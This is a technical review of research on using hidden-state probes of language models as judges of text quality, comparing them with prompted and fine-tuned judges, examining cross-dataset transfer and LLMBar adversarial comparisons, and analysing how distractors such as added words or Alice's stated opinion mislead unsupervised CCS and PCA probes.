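On the text-quality sets, the probes were compared with three prompting methods: direct scoring from 1 to 5, G-Eval's probability-weighted version of the same scores, and pairwise comparison with order averaging. Only pairwise comparison applies to the other sets. The prompts contained no worked examples and told the model to answer with a single score or choice, so it could not reason first.

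Direct scoring is a fairly weak baseline. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, found that a judge's ratings change from one sample to the next and cluster near the top of the scale, which produces many ties. Pairwise comparison with order averaging is a stronger baseline, because the averaging helps weak judges in particular. When Liu, Zhou and colleagues added order averaging to their own method, Mistral 7B's correlation for coherence on SummEval rose from 0.256 to 0.329, and GPT-3.5's from 0.368 to 0.385.

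### Results without labels

On MT-Bench, supervised and unsupervised probes both reached F1 scores of roughly 0.8, and prompting scored lower. This held for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models from 2 to 70 billion parameters.

Human raters agreed with each other about 80% of the time on MT-Bench, so 0.8 might look like human level. But the labels are majority votes, which are less noisy than one person's choice. Suppose each rater independently picks the better answer with probability $q$. Two raters then agree with probability

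$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

which equals 0.8 when $q$ is about 0.89. Under this simple model, a typical rater is right 89% of the time and the majority more often than that. A judge could therefore score well above 0.8.

On the other six datasets, unsupervised probes beat all the prompted judges in every case except one, with the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Maiya and colleagues show most of these scores only in charts, but they give numbers for Llama 3.1 70B probes fitted on one dataset and tested on another. The unsupervised probes scored between 0.70 and 0.77 on the text-quality sets, 0.78 on CaTeRS, and at least 0.95 on MCTACO and ROCStories.

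Within a model family, an unsupervised probe on a small model almost always did better than prompting a much larger one. Llama 3.1 70B has about nine times as many parameters as the 8B version and needs roughly nine times the computation per token. Maiya and colleagues conclude that using large models as judges may waste computation, and that prompting leaves some of a small model's ability unused. They expect the gap to narrow as newer models get better at following instructions.

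Part of the gap could come from the format of the answer. Maiya and colleagues describe writing the start of the reply for the contrast pairs, but not for the prompted judges. If the prompted judges had to start the reply themselves, the most likely first word may have been "Choice" or "Summary". The verdict would then depend on the relative probabilities of two unlikely tokens, "1" and "2", which might be a poor measure of the model's preference. One could check this by reporting the total probability of the two digits.

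The wording of the question can also matter. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots. When asked which of two stories was more creative, every chatbot-trained judge failed a basic competence check that both models without that training passed. When the text was scrambled, some of the chatbot-trained judges defaulted to one answer position. A model that does badly with one prompt might do better with another, and Maiya and colleagues give only one pairwise template for each dataset.

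### What labels add

On the same six datasets, fitting the probes to 5,000 labelled comparisons improved results further, more on text quality than on common sense. Maiya and colleagues' explanation is that qualities such as coherence and empathy are subjective, so the probe has to learn what these raters meant by them. Common-sense questions have objective answers, which a model can learn before anyone fits a probe.

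Another, simpler reason is that labels can't add much on MCTACO and ROCStories if unsupervised probes already score 0.95 or more there. The MT-Bench results also don't fit the earlier explanation very well, because the labels are again human opinions, yet supervised and unsupervised probes performed about equally. This may be because MT-Bench has only a few thousand votes, or because chat models have had so much training on preferences between chatbot answers.

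Comparing a supervised probe with a prompted judge may also be unfair, since only the probe has seen how the raters use their scale. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, tested how much this matters on SummEval, in which 16 systems each summarised the same 100 news articles and three experts rated every summary.

Haldar and colleagues had two newer models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B, rate the 1,600 summaries using G-Eval's weighting, and rounded each rating to a whole number. They then fitted probes to the median expert ratings of 1,280 summaries and tested them on the other 320. These probes take a hidden state from just before the model gives its score as input and don't use contrast pairs. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance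 level, and negative when two sources systematically disagree.

| Quality | Gemma 3: score | Gemma 3: probe | Qwen 3.5: score | Qwen 3.5: probe | One expert against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.679 | 0.590 | 0.679 | 0.601 |
| Consistency | 0.639 | 0.555 | 0.532 | 0.615 | 0.749 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.581 | −0.106 | 0.587 | 0.571 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.517 | 0.521 | 0.578 | 0.416 |

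The probes did better in seven of eight cases, although the gains on relevance are small enough to be noise. The last column gives a rough human benchmark, averaged over the three experts. This benchmark is low because the median of two raters is noisier than the median of three used to score the models, so a probe that exceeds it isn't necessarily better than an expert.

The fluency scores show how labels alone can make a difference. The experts gave 86% of the summaries a 5, but Gemma 3's score matched theirs only 13% of the time and was usually lower. This may be because all the summaries are in lowercase and the prompt told the judges to look for capitalisation errors. The judges still ranked the summaries partly correctly, with rank correlations of 0.25 for Gemma 3 and 0.30 for Qwen 3.5, so much of the disagreement was about where on the scale the scores belonged.

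Haldar and colleagues fitted the same kind of classifier to only the judge's probabilities for the five scores, to separate the effect of labels from that of hidden states. On fluency, this raised alpha to 0.380 for Gemma 3 and 0.392 for Qwen 3.5. Labels alone accounted for 80% of the probe's gain for Gemma 3 and 72% for Qwen 3.5. The remaining difference of about 0.2 is better evidence that the hidden states contain information missing from the output.

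Pairwise comparisons avoid some of this problem because a penalty that applies equally to both texts cancels out. They also leave little to refit, since the judge outputs a single probability and labels could only move the threshold. A fairer baseline for Maiya and colleagues' supervised probes would be a judge that also had access to the labels, for instance through worked examples in its prompt or fine-tuning.

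### Fine-tuning on the same labels

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the task, so that its own verdicts improve. Maiya and colleagues fine-tuned the three Gemma 2 models on 5,000 random comparisons. They tried full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. For a matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the correction is

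$$\Delta W \propto BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. Maiya and colleagues set $r$ to 64. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000, LoRA then trains 512,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

Supervised probes beat both kinds of fine-tuned judge at all three model sizes, on both text quality and common sense. On text quality, the fine-tuned judges did far worse than even the unsupervised probes, which used no labels. They were much more competitive on common sense.

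Maiya and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning adjusting far more weights than a probe has, so it probably needs many more labels to learn the raters' subjective standards. The contrast pairs also make the probe's task easier. The researchers expect fine-tuning to overtake probes given enough labels, but they did not measure how many it would need.

Another possible explanation is that the fine-tuning stopped too early. It lasted one epoch, so the model was trained on each of the 5,000 comparisons once. At 128 comparisons per weight update, for example, that would be only 39 updates. Logistic regression, by contrast, goes over the same comparisons until its weights settle. The results of fine-tuning also depend heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The paper doesn't give the learning rate or describe a search for a good one.

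The judges' performance on their own training examples could help distinguish the two explanations, but Maiya and colleagues report only performance on new comparisons. A judge that fits its training examples well but fails on new ones has too many weights for the number of training labels, as they suggest. A judge that does badly on both has probably had too little training. The better results on common sense are consistent with either explanation, because a judge that already gives good verdicts has less to learn.

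The experiment supports the claim that a probe is the better choice with 5,000 labels and little effort on tuning, and the probe also takes much less compute to fit. It doesn't show that probes beat carefully tuned fine-tuning on the same labels.

### Articles in both halves of the data

Maiya and colleagues split each dataset at random, which could put the same SummEval texts in both the training and test data. Sixteen summaries of one article make 120 pairs for each quality, and each summary appears in 15 of them. If Maiya and colleagues used all the pairs and split them in half, the chance that a summary in a test pair appeared in no training pair would be only 1 in 16,384.

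A supervised probe or a fine-tuned judge could benefit from this overlap by learning which summaries the raters liked. The probe for Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192 weights, more than the 5,000 comparisons used to fit it, so without a penalty on large weights it could fit almost any set of labels exactly. The prompted judges and the unsupervised probes used no labels, so the overlap can't explain why the unsupervised probes beat prompting. The gain from labels is less certain. When Maiya and colleagues moved probes to other datasets, the supervised ones usually did worse than the unsupervised ones.

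Splitting the data by article would still leave a related problem. SummEval contains summaries from the same 16 systems for every article, and some systems are better than others. A probe might identify a system from its style and predict that system's usual rating.

Haldar and colleagues also split their data without regard to article or system, and they examined whether their probes could have relied on either. The article explained almost none of the variance in the expert ratings, but the system explained up to 31% of it. They think it unlikely that their probes relied on the system. Such probes, they argue, should predict all four qualities about equally well, but features chosen for one quality predicted it better than features pooled from all four. Most of those differences were small, though, and 31% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, so a probe that detected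 only which system wrote a summary could predict the ratings fairly well. A more direct test would be to train the probes on some systems and test them on others.

### Stronger prompted judges

Maiya and colleagues tested models from 2024 and required them to answer immediately. Many judges now write out their reasoning first, but Wang and colleagues found that this often lowered accuracy, and *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (2025) reports similar results on SummEval.

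That study gave each judge an average score for its evaluations of the summaries. DeepSeek V3, which does not reason first, scored 0.399, higher than the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Qwen 2.5 32B, one of the models Maiya and colleagues probed, scored 0.393, higher than a version that DeepSeek had trained to reason. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.337 at high reasoning effort and 0.335 at low effort, so extra reasoning made almost no difference. Reasoning did help with some qualities, and R1 was particularly good at judging consistency, which requires checking a summary's claims against the article.

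Reasoning seems more useful when a judge has been trained to do it. *UniCreative* (2026) describes a judge of creative writing that generates criteria for each request and then compares two texts. The judge reached 80.7% agreement on a benchmark, against 73.1% for the general-purpose model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best models trained to choose a text without writing out their reasoning reached about 78%, so training without reasoning was enough for most of the advantage over Claude. HANNA also covers creative writing, but these percentages come from different data and can't be compared with Maiya and colleagues' F1 scores.

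Probes have also outperformed a newer commercial judge. *JudgeBreak* covers 95 settings, including creative writing, summarisation, safety and ten languages. Probes on Qwen3-32B averaged 78.1% accuracy in pairwise comparisons, compared with 70.1% for the best alternative. The alternatives were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with a plain prompt and several reward models, which are trained on human preferences to score answers. The choice of layer improved the probes' accuracy by 8 points on average, as much as their lead over the best alternative.

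Results varied widely between settings. The probes came first in only 43 of the 95, so some of their average lead comes from very large wins. On creative writing with expert labels, they were right 96% of the time, while reward models were right only 11% to 15% of the time, which means they usually preferred the worse text. Where human raters disagreed with each other, all methods were close to chance, and none scored above 57% on two of the datasets.

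*JudgeBreak* also compares the probes with a fairer baseline, a GPT-5.4 judge whose prompt a program had optimised. This judge came closer to the probes on some tasks, but it was still sensitive to the order of the texts and still did worse than the probes on the hardest creative and specialised material. Prompting is therefore a stronger baseline than it was in Maiya and colleagues' experiments, but probes trained on labels can still beat it, at least on tasks where general-purpose judges do badly.

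These newer results don't show how an unsupervised contrast-pair probe would compare with the same model after it had reasoned. To find out, one could have a recent open-weight model reason about each pair in both orders, then test its verdicts and the probe on articles that neither the model nor the probe was trained on. One could also fit a probe to the hidden states after the reasoning.

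## Transfer to new domains and adversarial comparisons

A probe that does well on held-out comparisons from its own dataset may have learned that dataset's peculiarities, such as the style of the systems that wrote its summaries. Maiya and colleagues therefore fitted probes on one dataset and tested them on another. They also took probes fitted on ordinary comparisons and tested them on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer often looks better. The unsupervised probes transferred very well between datasets, while the supervised ones did well from some datasets and badly from others. On LLMBar, both kinds usually lost less performance than prompting did.

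### Thirty transfers

For Llama 3.1 70B, Maiya and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on each of the six text-quality and common-sense datasets and tested each probe on the other five, which gives 30 F1 scores per kind. In the table below, the six middle columns show the supervised probes' scores, with one column per training set. The unsupervised probes share one column because their scores hardly depended on the training set.

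| Tested on | NEWSROOM | SummEval | HANNA | ROCStories | MCTACO | CaTeRS | Unsupervised, any training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEWSROOM | – | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| SummEval | 0.66 | – | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| HANNA | 0.67 | 0.62 | – | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.70–0.71 |
| ROCStories | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.79 | – | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.98–0.99 |
| MCTACO | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.96 | – | 0.74 | 0.95 |
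| CaTeRS | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.77 | – | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

The supervised probes average 0.73 over all 30 transfers, and the unsupervised probes average 0.83. A supervised probe scored higher in only five cases, each time by 0.01.

Twelve of the 30 supervised scores are no higher than 0.67, which a judge can reach on balanced data by always picking the first text. Maiya and colleagues don't list prompting scores alongside these, so it is unclear whether a supervised probe trained on a different domain still beats prompting the model.

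### One direction in six datasets

The unsupervised scores would barely change if PCA found nearly the same direction in every dataset. Maiya and colleagues checked this with cosine similarity, which for two directions $w$ and $v$ is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{w \cdot v}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine between two directions is 1 or −1 if they lie on the same line and 0 if they are at right angles. Between most pairs of unsupervised probes, its absolute value was above 0.7. That can't be a coincidence, because two random directions in this model's 8,192-dimensional hidden states typically have a cosine with an absolute value of about 0.01.

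The probes can have almost identical scores despite a cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees, because the score depends only on how each probe sorts the contrast differences. These differences vary far more along some directions than others. If two probes share the direction with the most variance, they will mostly agree, even if they differ along directions with little variance.

The supervised probes are a more extreme case. The cosine similarities between them clustered close to zero, yet the probe trained on MCTACO scored 0.99 on ROCStories, and the probe trained on ROCStories scored 0.96 on MCTACO. Unless this pair's cosine was an exception, two probes can be nearly orthogonal and still give nearly the same answers.

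Two nearly orthogonal probes can give highly correlated outputs. For example, probes with weights (0.1, 1, 0) and (0.1, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of about 0.01. If the contrast differences have a variance of 10,000 along the first axis and 1 along the other two, and the axes are uncorrelated, each probe's output has a variance of 0.01 × 10,000 + 1 = 101. The covariance of the two outputs is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, so their correlation is 100/101, or about 0.99. A feature with a large variance can dominate the output even when its weight is small, so the other weights can vary widely with little effect on the correlation.

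Something similar may occur in small models. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) computed a direction for each of three datasets by subtracting the average hidden state for wrong answers from the state for the correct answer, then averaging the differences over 50 questions. The datasets were ARC, a set of school science questions; biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU; and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, every pair of directions had a cosine below 0.15 in absolute value. The ARC direction still beat the models' own token probabilities by 6 to 20 percentage points on related MMLU subjects, but it failed on TruthfulQA. A low cosine is therefore weak evidence that two probes detect different things.

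### Why supervised probes transfer unevenly

Probes fitted on story endings or questions about time scored 0.71 to 0.78 on the three text-quality sets, while supervised probes fitted on one of those sets scored only 0.62 to 0.67 on the others.

Maiya and colleagues explain that a supervised probe can use task-specific information, which pulls its direction away from the features that all tasks share. The forum post *How well do truth probes generalise?* makes the related point that human labels encourage a truth probe to predict what people would call correct instead of what the model believes.

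The table supports a version of this explanation. On ROCStories and MCTACO, the unsupervised direction matches the labels almost perfectly, so logistic regression gains little from using other features. The supervised probes trained on these two datasets score within 0.02 of the unsupervised ones on every test set. On the other four datasets, the unsupervised direction disagrees with roughly a quarter of the labels, and logistic regression uses other features to fit those labels. CaTeRS follows this pattern even though its labels are objective. The unsupervised probes reach only 0.78 there, and the supervised probe trained on CaTeRS transfers worst of all.

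Those other features could be real but specific to one dataset, such as what one group of raters meant by coherence or the quirks of the systems that produced the summaries. They could also be noise, since the probe has enough weights to fit chance patterns in the labels that won't help on another dataset.

A stronger penalty on large weights could help show whether the text-quality probes are mostly fitting noise or have learned something specific to the task. If they are mostly fitting noise, the penalty should improve their scores on other datasets without lowering their scores on new comparisons from their own. If they have learned something specific to the task, scores on their own dataset should fall. Maiya and colleagues suggest that more, or more varied, training data might also make the supervised directions more alike.

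### What the probe takes from the new dataset

The meaning of "transfer" here depends on which averages Maiya and colleagues subtracted from the test data, which they don't specify. In the earlier worked example, the first number of the raw difference was 7 when Choice 1 was better and 3 when it wasn't, with a mean of 5. On a new dataset, the digit might have a larger effect, making the values 10 and 6. Subtracting the old mean leaves 5 and 1, so the probe picks Choice 1 every time. Subtracting the new mean of 8 leaves 2 and −2, so the probe is always right.

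The constant unsupervised scores suggest that the means came from each test set. If they came from the training set instead, the threshold would shift by a different amount for each training set, and scores on the text-quality sets, where many comparisons are presumably close to the threshold, should vary by more than 0.01. Another possible explanation is that the digit has nearly the same effect in all six datasets, since the replies follow the same template. If the means did come from the test sets, only the probe's weights transferred.

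*Will the Judge Flip?* uses a stricter test. Its probes predict whether a judge's verdict will change when the two texts swap places. The paper fits them on all 534 pairs from the benchmark JudgeBench, then applies them unchanged to MT-Bench, where their AUROC ranged from 0.685 to 0.853 across judges. AUROC depends only on how the examples are ranked, so it would not reveal a misplaced threshold. But the probes' probabilities also had a lower mean squared error than a constant prediction based on how often verdicts flipped on JudgeBench. This is evidence that probes can transfer without adjustment, although predicting whether a verdict will flip is a different task from picking the better text.

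The direction's sign raises a similar problem, because Maiya and colleagues don't explain how they set it. If they used labels from the training set, the results show that the same end of the direction means "better" in all six datasets. If they set it separately on each test set, the results show only that the same axis separates better from worse.

### A feature of judgement, or of the expected reply

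Maiya and colleagues conclude that the unsupervised probes find a general feature of belief or judgement, which the model uses, or at least represents, whatever the task. Such a feature would explain the transfer scores, but so would a simpler one.

Before the model reads the digit in "Choice 1", it has assigned that digit a probability, and the digit's hidden state may encode whether the model predicted it. This signal would change with the answer, as PCA on contrast differences requires, and would exist in all six datasets. A probe that detected it would identify the better text as often as the model's own prediction did. Maiya and colleagues raise a similar possibility after finding that removing the probe direction barely affects the verdict. They suggest that the probes, especially the unsupervised ones, may detect the model's "belief in its own utterances" rather than a feature of evaluation.

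Other work makes this plausible. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe on the first turn of a conversation, froze it, and applied it again after the user's next message. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading tracked the answer the model kept. The model gave its own answers to questions in that experiment, whereas researchers supply the replies in the contrast pairs.

The main objection to the idea that these probes read only the expected reply is that they did better than the prompted judges, and such probes should do no better. However, the prompted judges may have had to start the reply themselves, and the model's expectation after "the more coherent summary is Choice" could be more accurate than their verdicts.

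Comparing the probe with the model's own output would not require running the model again, because processing a contrast pair already produces the probabilities of "1" and "2" just before the digit. A researcher could convert these to log-odds, subtract the average to remove position bias, and compare the result with the probe's reading on every pair. If the two almost always agree, the probe is an indirect way of reading the output. The pairs where they disagree would show whether the probe contains any information beyond that output.

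The six tasks may be less different than their subject matter suggests, because every one ends with a choice between the same two digits, in almost the same sentence. Armstrong and colleagues, whose answers were free text, found much less overlap between tasks. They also cite earlier work by Orgad and colleagues in which probes for correctness transferred between similar tasks but not between different ones. The six-task results aren't directly comparable with those of Armstrong and colleagues, whose three-way comparison of directions used models of 1 to 2 billion parameters and averages of labelled examples instead of PCA. Armstrong and colleagues have also since given their paper a more sceptical title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so they may have revised some of these results. The obvious next test is to fit a probe on prompts that end in "1" or "2" and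 try it on prompts that end in "A" or "B", or in the texts themselves.

Results from Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that a direction's consistency across questions is limited evidence of what it represents. When they subtracted the hidden state for a question without an answer from the state with the correct answer, the resulting direction was more consistent across questions than their main one, but it mostly reflected the presence of an answer. Using this direction to choose answers in Gemma-2-2B gave the correct one 27.6% of the time, against 66.5% for the direction that compared correct answers with wrong ones. Contrast pairs avoid this problem because both copies contain an answer.

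### LLMBar

The difference between judging the texts and expecting a reply matters most when the model expects the wrong reply. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built LLMBar to produce such cases. Each item has an instruction and two answers, only one of which follows it. On a sample of 80 items, two experts agreed 94% of the time.

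The main benchmark has 419 items. For the 100 in the Natural subset, Zeng and colleagues took pairs from existing datasets and edited or discarded any without an objectively better answer. The other 319 are adversarial. In Neighbor, the largest adversarial subset, one answer is a weak model's response to the given instruction, and the other is a stronger source's response to a similar instruction. The second answer is often better written but beside the point. Zeng and colleagues then ran four ChatGPT-based judges on each adversarial item, showing the two answers in both orders, and dropped the item if most of the eight verdicts were right.

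They also made five smaller case-study sets, which Maiya and colleagues included. The table below shows the percentage accuracy of two judges from 2023 when the prompt contained general rules, such as prioritizing whether an answer honestly carries out the instruction. The sizes of the last four case-study sets can be calculated from the reported percentages.

| Subset | Pairs | What the judge has to notice | GPT-4 | LLaMA-2-70B |
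|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100 | Which answer follows the instruction | 95.5 | 80.5 |
| Neighbor | 134 | One answer fits a similar instruction from the same dataset | 78.7 | 24.6 |
| GPTInst | 92 | One answer fits a variant that GPT-4 wrote | 86.4 | 30.4 |
| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4 made one answer attractive but unhelpful or wrong | 77.7 | 56.4 |
| Manual | 46 | Misleading pairs that the researchers wrote by hand | 80.4 | 37.0 |
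| Constraint | 89 | Only one answer meets a rule, such as having exactly 23 words | 46.6 | 21.3 |
| Normal | 59 | One answer is helpful and the other isn't | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| Negation | 59 | The instruction asks for an unhelpful answer | 97.5 | 5.9 |
| Base-9 | 54 | One answer adds two numbers in base 9, as asked | 21.3 | 50.9 |
| Base-10 | 54 | The same sums, but in base 10 | 63.9 | 49.1 |

LLaMA-2-70B, a predecessor of the Llama 3.1 model that Maiya and colleagues probed, scored far below chance on several subsets, so it evidently preferred the attractive answer instead of guessing. On Base-9 it scored close to 50% because it chose almost entirely by position, giving the same verdict in both orders for only 5.6% of the pairs.

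The Base-10 subset is the ordinary counterpart of Base-9, so Maiya and colleagues aren't quite right to describe every subset except Natural and Normal as designed to mislead judges. Base-9 and Base-10 contain the same problems, each with the same two answers. For 75 + 48, the answers are 134, which is correct in base 9, and 123, which is correct in base 10.

### Probes on adversarial comparisons

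Maiya and colleagues fitted probes only on Natural and Normal and tested them on the other subsets. In the training pairs, the better answer usually looks better too, so a probe could learn either quality or appearance. In the adversarial pairs, the worse answer usually looks better, so a probe that had learned appearance would do worse than chance.

With Llama 3.1 70B, prompting and both kinds of probe all did worse on the adversarial subsets. The probes' performance dropped clearly less than prompting's on all but one subset, and Maiya and colleagues cite Constraint as a notable example. The probes were also generally more robust than prompting in Llama 3.1 8B and in Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B, most obviously in Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model.

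This counts against the idea that the probes merely repeat the verdict, since they should then have fallen just as far. The supervised probes' result is particularly impressive because Natural and Normal together contain only about 160 pairs. Negation is an even harder test because it reuses the answers from Normal with the labels reversed, so a probe that had memorised which answers were good would get those pairs wrong.

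But a smaller loss doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. On Constraint, a judge that is unaffected by polish and can't count words would be right half the time. That is no better than chance, though it would look robust next to a prompted judge at 21%. A probe has to score well above chance to show that the model has detected the broken rule.

The subsets are also small. If a judge is right 70% of the time, the standard error is about 7 percentage points on the 46 pairs in Manual and 4 points on the 134 in Neighbor. The five models agree, which makes it less likely that the overall pattern is noise, but they were tested on the same pairs and belong to only two families.

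Better prompts would have given the probes a stronger baseline. Zeng and colleagues combined the general rules with two extra steps, in which the judge first lists criteria for the instruction and writes its own answer for reference. This raised GPT-4's accuracy on the four main adversarial subsets from 73.1% with a plain prompt to 82.8%. On Base-9, the extra steps raised it from 21.3% to 93.5%, probably because working out the sum first makes the error easy to spot. A probe can't benefit from such steps when the model has to answer immediately. The steps helped LLaMA-2-70B much less. Its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 16.1% on Negation and fell from 21.3% to 20.2% on Constraint, so probes might keep their advantage over prompting in weaker models.

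Mukherjee and Sitaram later reported results on LLMBar, but they trained their probes on its adversarial pairs, where a probe can learn that the shorter answer is usually the better one. Their results therefore don't establish how well probes trained on ordinary comparisons transfer to adversarial ones.

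## Why the strongest direction may not be the preference

An unsupervised probe finds the preference only if the preference varies more than anything else in the contrast differences. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested a similar assumption for questions with correct answers in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) by adding irrelevant text to the prompts. In prompts about film reviews, adding a random word or a fictional character's opinion was enough to make unsupervised probes ignore the review. They also proved that the loss behind Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the main method of Burns and colleagues, doesn't distinguish knowledge from any other yes-or-no feature.

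### The loss behind Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns and colleagues based CCS on a property of truth: a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. They argued that few other features in a language model would behave this way. CCS trains a linear probe to give each member of a contrast pair a probability of being true. If these probabilities are $p_i^+$ and $p_i^-$, the loss for the pair is

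$$L_i = \big[p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p_i^+,\, p_i^-\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make it zero by always returning 0.5, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. After training, the probability of the first answer is the average of $p_i^+$ and $1 - p_i^-$.

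Farquhar and colleagues' first theorem concerns an arbitrary yes-or-no feature of the questions, $h(q_i)$, which is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. In text comparisons, $h$ could be 1 when Choice 1 is the longer text, or when both texts are about sport. Now take a probe with $p_i^+ = h(q_i)$ and $p_i^- = 1 - h(q_i)$. Substituting these into the loss gives

$$L_i = \big[h(q_i) - (1 - (1 - h(q_i)))\big]^2 + \min\{h(q_i),\, 1 - h(q_i)\}^2 = 0$$

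The first bracket is $h(q_i) - h(q_i)$, and the second term vanishes because either $h(q_i)$ or $1 - h(q_i)$ is 0. The final prediction is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[h(q_i) + 1 - (1 - h(q_i))\big] = h(q_i)$$

The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, but its answers depend only on $h$. In the sport example, it would pick Choice 1 for every pair about sport and Choice 2 for every other pair.

A second theorem shows that any probe's answers can be changed arbitrarily without changing its loss. Replacing both probabilities with one minus their values reverses an answer, so 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The sum is still 0.1 away from 1, so the first term of the loss stays the same. The second term would change, so Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetric version that also treats probabilities near 1 as confident.

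These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. The probe in the proof can be any function, whereas CCS fits a linear probe with a sigmoid, whose output never quite reaches 0 or 1. But the theorems still undermine the original rationale for CCS. If CCS finds the truth, the consistency of truth can't be the whole reason, because every other yes-or-no feature can be made just as consistent.

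The theorems do not apply to PCA, which doesn't use the CCS loss. PCA's weakness is that it picks the direction with the most variance, which may belong to any feature. In practice, the two methods behave similarly. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agreed on more answers than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. Laurito and colleagues' explanation is that the contrast differences vary most along a direction where the two centred hidden states lie far from zero on opposite sides. A probe along that direction tends to have a low CCS loss as well, because the distance from zero makes it confident and the opposite signs make it consistent.

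### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues experimented on DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla and two 11-billion-parameter T5 models, one of them fine-tuned to follow instructions. In the first experiment, each contrast pair consisted of two prompts with the same film review, one calling its sentiment "positive" and the other "negative". The researchers added "Banana" to the end of both prompts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half.

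On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods classified the original reviews well, but their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50% when the words were added. PCA separated Banana from Shed instead, as did many of the 50 CCS runs, which differed only in their starting weights. Logistic regression still recovered the sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues measured its accuracy on the training data, but Laurito and colleagues later repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B with separate test data and got 94%. So the sentiment was still in the hidden states, but it was no longer the most prominent feature.

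This test is harsher than a typical text comparison. The added word came after the answer and the probe read the last token, so it read the hidden state of "Banana" or "Shed" itself. A judge's probe instead reads the answer digit, where Schouten and Bloem usually found the correct answer to be more prominent than it was one token later.

The second experiment placed the distraction before the answer. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then randomly added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The unsupervised probes on Chinchilla predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment at every layer. A single mention did not mislead the probes on the instruction-tuned T5, but repeating the opinion several times had a similar effect. The T5 result is mildly reassuring for LLM judges, which are usually instruction-tuned too.

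Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe could have detected whether the answer repeated the word in Alice's opinion, rather than anything as sophisticated as her belief. Similarly, if a judging prompt mentions "Choice 1" in passing, a probe could detect whether the answer repeats that phrase and miss the model's preference.

One of their datasets, DBpedia, closely resembles a judging prompt. It lists two possible topics for a text as "Choice 1" and "Choice 2" and ends with one of the two digits. In this format, the random words interfered less on Chinchilla, because the first principal component corresponded to the correct answer and the second to the random word. But Alice's stated opinion usually prevailed here too.

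In a subtler version using the same dataset, Alice gave no opinion on the question itself, but in the worked examples she always answered wrongly about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS runs on Chinchilla then gave wrong answers about companies, while PCA remained accurate. Laurito and colleagues tried to replicate this on three other models and found high accuracy throughout.

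Ordinary changes of wording can matter as well. PCA did better with Chinchilla on TruthfulQA when the prompt said to interpret each question literally. Laurito and colleagues found the same with Mistral-7B on another set of true and false claims. PCA's accuracy was 66% with a plain prompt and 79% with the literal instructions, while logistic regression scored 81% with both. They attribute the difference to the quality of the knowledge that the prompt leads the model to simulate. But logistic regression's unchanged accuracy suggests that the wording simply made the same information more prominent.

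Burns and colleagues had reported that the accuracy of CCS varied about half as much between prompts as that of the model's own answers. When they began the prompt with incorrectly answered questions, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. Misleading context can therefore affect the output more than the probe. Unlike Alice's opinion, however, those wrong answers were not about the question being asked.

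### Centring within clusters

Subtracting one member of a contrast pair from the other may not remove the effect of "Banana", even though both contain the word. Laurito and colleagues explain that a model may also represent combinations of features, such as a particular answer together with a particular word, so that the effect of the answer depends on the word. Suppose changing the answer shifts the hidden state by 7 along some axis in the Banana prompts and by 3 in the Shed prompts. Centring subtracts the average shift, 5, and leaves 2 for Banana and −2 for Shed, so the contrast differences now separate the two words perfectly.

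The judge's probe relies on a decomposition of hidden states that assumes the digit has the same effect in every comparison. Anything that changes this effect, such as the topic of the texts or the wording of the question, could create an unwanted feature in the same way.

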